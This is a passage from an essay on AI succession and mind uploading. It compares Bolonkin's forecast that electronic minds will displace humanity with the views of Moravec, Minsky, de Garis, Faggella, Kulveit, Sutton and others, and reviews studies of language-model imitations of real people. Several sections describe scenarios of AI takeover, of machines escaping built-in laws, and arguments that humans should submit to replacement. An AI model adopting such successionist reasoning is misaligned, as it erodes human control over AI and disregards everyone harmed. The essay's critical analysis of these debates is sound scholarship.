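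Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Turchin distinguishes how similar a copy is from whether it will be the same person, and he leaves the second question to the future AI as well. Bolonkin's definition of personality covers only similarity. He could have avoided the bedside scene by replacing the brain piece by piece, as Hans Moravec had proposed. His proposals for artificial organs suggested this approach, but he went directly from replacing kidneys to making a recording.

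The question is easier for a widow or a child. Turchin calls what they want "immortality-for-other", which requires only that the copy behave like the person they knew, and researchers can at least test whether it does.

### Imitations of real people

Bolonkin dismissed neural networks, but they are now the obvious tool for his 2019 method. Language models are large neural networks, and a model given a file about someone can try to answer questions as that person would.

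Turchin tried it on himself. He and Sitelew gave several models a file of facts about his life and, where they fit, 15 years of his diaries. After about a month's work, he estimated that the imitation got 70% of the facts and 20% of his "vibe" right, and had almost no capacity for original insight. He did most of the grading himself and showed samples to two friends. The imitation was also cruder and more aggressive than he is, probably because the models filled gaps with stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. Turchin and Sitelew call this the only immortality technology that works as of 2024, but the same summary says, more plausibly, that it is not digital immortality.

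Larger studies give firmer numbers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing those answers:

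| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Adding the interview and surveys closes about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics alone and people's consistency in their own answers, which is impressive for a few hours of material. But the added material did not improve predictions in the money games. The average error was 0.29 with the full material and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. This is awkward for Bolonkin, who wanted to infer the rules by which people make decisions, because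 the games were where participants made decisions with something at stake.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that imitations captured much less of people's individuality. The researchers built imitations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put 19 new studies to both the people and their imitations. On a measure where random answers score 0.629, the imitations scored 0.748. Imitations built from only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference well within chance. The correlation between people and their imitations, which would be 1 if the imitations perfectly matched how people differ from each other, averaged 0.20. It was 0.145 with demographics alone, so the other answers added only a little. These results differ from those of Park and colleagues partly because the measures differ, since it is easier to match many of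 one person's answers than to predict how people will differ on a single new question.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) helps to explain the weak results. Suchecki and Florès used two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to build 14,000 imitations of European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. The imitations' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer, so the imitations were more typical than the people they stood for. Running a model again did not restore the missing individuality, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the individual variation among humans.

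In tests with personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that models often stayed close to population averages, and that a low average error did not show they had captured a particular person. Bolonkin's plan to record everything would supply more data, but that may not solve the problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) attributes the bottleneck more to how a model uses its data about a person than to the amount of data.

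Even a perfect survey score would fall short of what Bolonkin wanted. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that a good copy should match the range of things a person might do, and so should drift away from the original as the original would have drifted from his earlier self. He also expects a spouse to be harder to fool than a stranger. Turchin and Sitelew describe an imitation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that offers some evidence that people familiar with the original are harder to fool. Ordinary readers could not tell its answers from his, but experts did better than chance.

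### Copying the brain itself

The 1998 method has since been applied to a fruit fly's brain. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a software replica with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses making a simulated body walk and groom itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that the replica cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. A human brain would be harder to copy because it has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Even if a person were copied in the same way, the copy might, at best, remember everything up to the scan and nothing after it.

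Mapping neurons has become far cheaper since the first complete wiring diagram, that of a roundworm, which cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recording a living brain's activity is harder. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method has yet captured the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Stanford now plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, with five years of data collection, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's feasibility and usefulness. Bolonkin's forecast of immortality by 2020 was wrong by a wide margin, and nothing in this work suggests that human transfer is close.

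### Who would be transferred

In 1999 Bolonkin wavered over whether transfer would be available only to a small elite or to most people in industrial countries. He imagined that a dictator might also promise it to scientists whose work the dictator needed, to take effect when they began to die. By 2019, according to Wang's summary, he was describing a gradual transition that would benefit humanity. This seems to contradict his prediction that electronic minds would displace humanity.

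The two positions can be reconciled. If nearly everyone moved into an electronic body in old age, the biological population would shrink without anyone being killed, and E-beings would replace biological humans because people had changed bodies. People who refused, or who lived in countries too poor to pay, would still be left behind on a planet that E-beings were mining.

The gradual version also depends on transfer becoming cheap before E-brains take charge. So far AI is ahead of transfer technology. It is already proving famous conjectures, while the emulated fly cannot remember anything. If AI stays ahead, E-brains will decide who gets transferred, and in Bolonkin's account they have little reason to be generous.

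Bolonkin's definition of a person raises a further difficulty. He expected E-beings to grant equal rights only to their equals, and he thought they would be equals because each could load everything the E-society knew. A retired teacher who moved into an electronic body would have to do the same. But if her personality is the sum of the information in her brain, adding a whole civilization's knowledge to a few gigabytes of memories would make her almost entirely someone else. If she declined, she would remain a lower mind among higher ones and, by Bolonkin's account, would not be granted equal rights.

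## How Bolonkin's view compares with other views on AI succession

In the 1990s, around the time Bolonkin first stated his thesis, other cyberneticists, a leading roboticist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence also published forecasts in which electronic minds take over from biological ones. People at AI companies now debate the same prospect. Nearly all of these writers viewed the successors more favorably than Bolonkin did, or wanted some assurance about them before humanity gave way.

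### Immortality for those who choose it

One of the two references in Bolonkin's 1999 essay is to a dialogue by the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin (not the Alexey Turchin who wrote on indirect uploading). Valentin Turchin's main idea was the metasystem transition, a step in evolution at which separate systems come under a new level of control, as single cells did in the first animals. Bolonkin's ladder of complexity resembles this idea, and the citation shows that he knew of Turchin's work. Bolonkin's views also resemble those of some later writers, but that is not evidence that they had read him.

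In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality* (1993, revised 1997), Turchin, Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen held that a human being is a form of organization of matter, which might survive even a complete change of material. Bolonkin had called a person a sum of information. The difference matters for Dubrovsky's objection that a chip full of facts about a person is only a book about that person, because a book contains information but has no working system of control.

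The three men imagined a computer that worked beside someone for years and learned to anticipate their every reaction. When the person died, the computer "might carry on as if nothing had happened". Bolonkin's later plan to record a life is similar and has the same weakness, since a machine can predict someone without being that person.

*Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1993) differs from Bolonkin more sharply over who would join the new immortal beings. It says that people must join freely, and suggests that only a small part of humanity would. It describes life as a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises, so that plankton and other simple organisms still make up most of the living matter on Earth. Bolonkin also saw life as a pyramid, but he expected the beings at the top to dig up the base for minerals.

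The history of life favors the cyberneticists on this point, but their picture is still not very comforting for anyone who declines to join. They expected the small group that joined to "ultimately control the Universe", and they did not explain why it would go on respecting everyone else's wishes. Those who declined might survive, as plankton have, without any say in what the group does.

### Machines as children

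The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "artificial progeny". In *After Life* he admitted that it would be disappointing to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted people to transfer their minds so that they could take part. He also accepted that transferred minds would trade memories and skills until most of what anyone remembered had happened to somebody else, and that identity would lose its present meaning. Bolonkin did not mention this consequence.

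In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec described the future of people who stayed human. Robots would run whole companies, human voters would tax them, and governments would lower the retirement age towards birth until nearly everyone lived on a pension. The robots would have no vote, and engineers would build an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into each company's character. Bolonkin later claimed that a higher mind had never served a lower one, but Moravec had already offered worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as counterexamples and argued that engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving.

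Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space. There they would join runaway companies as "Exes", free to redesign themselves. Moravec expected most Exes to stay decent, because immortal beings with long memories would have reason to protect their reputations. But he also expected that the slow would be preyed on, and thought this might usually happen to humans who left Earth late.

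The weak point of Moravec's plan is that built-in laws would matter less with distance from human voters, as he conceded. He also conceded that space would develop faster than Earth's tame economy. He suggested that law-abiding companies could defend the planet, but their rivals would be growing faster than they were.

His tone remained cheerful even when he described a future similar to Bolonkin's. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he thought people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. He did not lament this, because he expected the machines to share our goals and values.

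Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children". Minsky (1994) answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them" because he expected people to replace their worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, and eventually everything. He rejected the objection that machines would lack consciousness, writing that every proof of it assumed a "magical spark" with no detectable properties.

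Minsky also tried out his ideas on several audiences, and at least three-quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. Bolonkin had asked rhetorically who would refuse an electronic body. Minsky's polls suggest that many people would, although the polls were informal and healthy people at a lecture may feel differently when they are dying.

Bolonkin also used the language of birth but drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that humanity had given birth to electronic civilization, then pointed out that people feel no gratitude to the apes and kill them when convenient. Either family comparison is weak evidence of how machines will treat people. Human children usually love their parents because of a long evolutionary history and a long childhood, and machines have neither. Whether machines will care about people depends on whether engineers can make them care.

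### A war over godlike machines

The artificial-brain researcher Hugo de Garis concluded that nobody could count on machines to respect the humans who made them. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. He thought such a machine might exterminate us with as little hesitation as we feel in swatting a mosquito.

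De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects, or godlike artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, almost as a religion, and would regard stopping at the human level as a "cosmic tragedy". "Terrans" would answer that humanity can be sure of avoiding extermination only if it never builds them. De Garis felt both ways himself. He ran a research group that built artificial brains, and he wrote that the prospect of godlike creatures filled him with awe and that some of the possible outcomes terrified him.

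Like Bolonkin, he thought military and commercial rivalry would drive the work forward, but he thought a mass movement might stop it. He imagined the movement starting at home, as owners of household robots noticed each new model getting closer to them in intelligence. Bolonkin agreed that every man, woman and child would protest against the end of humanity, but he didn't expect the protest to change anything.

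No such war has broken out, though the two camps are easy to recognize. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that this was terrifying.

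### The worthy successor

Moravec wrote in 1994 that humanity might produce "a worthy successor". Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made worthiness a condition for succession. *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel in Vox, describes Faggella's invitation-only symposium on the subject, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

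Faggella argued there that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity, which carries it now, may not be its best carrier. If AI could take consciousness much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) takes Faggella to mean that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed that AI would succeed us but no longer does.

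The duty applies only to a worthy machine, so Faggella has a reason for caution that Bolonkin lacked. The Lifeboat Foundation describes Faggella's aim as a worthy successor "through responsible AI development", and he has written on the international governance of AI.

Some of his guests set a lower standard. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A library also preserves human text, so it would meet the same standard. A biologist expected only a select group of people to make the transition, similar to Bolonkin's list of a few thousand leaders, scientists and rich people.

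### The case against replacement

Samuel rejects ranking humans against their successors from a cosmic viewpoint. She argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". She does not want to freeze the species as it is, and she points out that people have always changed themselves and that even farming reshaped our jaws. She thinks humanists have to say what they want humanity to become, and that Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" is not enough of a guide. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had already objected, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), that talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what matters most about being human.

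A successionist has a good reply to Samuel. Even if value is always value to someone, a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life would be valuable to it. There might be trillions of such lives, and Samuel's principle gives us no reason to count them for less than ours.

But this reply justifies only letting the AI exist alongside people. To justify replacing them, the successionist has to add up the value in all these lives and say that a larger total makes up for the loss of everyone now alive, even though it would not compensate any of them. Samuel and Faggella therefore disagree about a more basic question than AI, which is whether a world can be better when it is worse for everyone who was there to begin with.

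In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit examines why such ideas spread. He argues that many people who build AI know the argument that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, and that an ideology that makes them heroes of cosmic evolution relieves them of this conflict. He says such an ideology can draw on many existing ideas, including contempt for human beings, claims that AI deserves higher moral standing, and stories in which AI succession is destiny.

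Bolonkin fits this account in part. He wrote that people are clever only from their own point of view, and he presented their replacement as a law of nature. But he designed space launchers, so he had no AI career to justify. The discomfort he relieved was more likely the fear of death. He brought it up when he turned from the end of humanity to a dying person who would welcome new organs.

But a comforting belief can still be true, and one could also explain away the fear of AI as flattering people who like to feel that they have seen a danger others missed. Kulveit acknowledges that his main argument doesn't address whether successionism is true, and he gives separate reasons for rejecting it. He argues that people are far from the limits of their own wisdom, so any decision to hand over to AI should wait until humanity is wiser. He also argues that succession would likely come about through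 force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. Finally, he separates the question of whether some form of succession might one day be desirable from whether the form we are likely to get would be good.

Successionists can answer that waiting is dangerous too, because humans might destroy themselves first and leave no minds behind. They can add that succession needs no force if people move into electronic bodies by choice. This second answer is weaker for people who choose not to move, because they would have to live with whatever the others become.

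### What the disagreements turn on

The writers who expect or welcome succession give quite different answers to the practical questions:

| | Who the heirs are | What the heirs must be like | People who stay biological | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolonkin, 1999 | New machines and some transferred people | No condition | Zoos, reservations or death | Submit |
| Principia Cybernetica Web | People merged with machines | They preserve free will | Probably the majority, with no cosmic role | Make immortality a goal |
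| Moravec | Both machines and former humans | Law-abiding on Earth, free in space | Comfortable retirement | Control robots through law and taxes |
| Minsky | Rebuilt people and newly designed minds | Able to keep growing | Left open | Decide which minds to make |
| De Garis | New machines | Nobody can guarantee anything | Possible extermination | Debate whether to build them |
| Faggella | New machines | Conscious and more valuable than us | May die out | Build and govern AI with care |

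Minsky dismissed the distinction between "us" and "them" because he expected people to rebuild themselves. So far AI has come first, and nobody has transferred a human mind. His view would look much stronger if brain replacement began to work soon, but if it stays decades behind AI, our successors will be separate from us, even if we speak of them fondly.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, also distinguishes transformed humans from entirely new machines. Torres objects to the term "AI successionism" because it draws attention only to people who favor new machines, while many others in Silicon Valley want a digital posthumanity descended from us. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out either way, since they would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources. Bolonkin forecasts nearly the same outcome, but Torres is appalled by it. Both would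 have to reconsider if stronger minds reliably looked after weaker ones that were no use to them. People do this only sometimes, for instance when they keep miners off land to protect its wildlife.

Bolonkin's case depends heavily on the claim that no one can stop AI, and Faggella's depends on it much less. An international halt that held for ten years would remove Bolonkin's main reason for submission. Faggella could still argue that we ought to build a worthy successor, because his argument rests on the successor's value.

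Bolonkin's kind of reasoning is common in 2026, usually with a milder conclusion. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a researcher at a large AI lab who thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence, and who therefore sees no alternative to permanent rule by an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. Under this outcome, called handover, people survive but no longer decide their future. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is rough at best, because Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. Amodei rejected handover in late November, but Williams doubts his sincerity and reports that the public strongly dislikes the idea.

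Faggella's view depends more than the others on whether AI is conscious. If a reliable test showed that advanced AI felt nothing, what he wants to pass on would end with the last human, and he would have to oppose the succession. Minsky would not accept that there was anything to test, and Bolonkin did not require the successors to be conscious. But no reliable test exists, and a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, so by Faggella's own standard, nobody can yet justify handing over to AI.

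That brings him closer to Kulveit. Both could accept some succession in the far future, and they differ mainly over who should decide and how long to wait. How much is lost by waiting depends on the risk that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over a century. Someone who cares only about getting a worthy heir should then still wait if a century of work would raise the chance of one from 50% to 60%. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through the century falls to about 37%, and waiting that long would make a worthy heir less likely. Historical evidence about nuclear weapons and pandemics could therefore change both men's views, at least in principle.

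### Where Bolonkin belongs

The 1999 essay clearly fits the weaker form of successionism, the view that nobody should resist replacement. Bolonkin never said plainly whether he thought replacement would be good. He opened by asking whether it was "good or evil for human civilization" and called his own scenario grim. He came closest to an answer when he offered the consolation that humanity might be the first in the galaxy to give birth to an electronic civilization.

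His closest counterpart is the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines might "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. Kulveit also quotes him comparing AI to children whom we guide and teach until they grow into their own beings. Bolonkin, by contrast, thought that any aliens able to reach Earth would come as "cruel colonizers", and he expected the E-society to treat us in much the same way. He also allowed that electronic civilizations might go to war with each other.

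Bolonkin asked humanity to give way to successors that he did not describe as kinder or more peaceful than people. He also did not say whether their lives would be worth having, which Faggella would want to know. Moravec would want laws built into them, but Bolonkin thought such laws were hopeless.

The label fits the gradual transition in his 2019 essay much less well. There, humanity's successors are mostly people, or at least copies of them, which puts him closer to Valentin Turchin and Joslyn than to Sutton. Torres would probably still count him among those who want the biological species to end. Bolonkin might have replied that its members had only changed bodies, but that would be true only if the copies were the same people as the originals.
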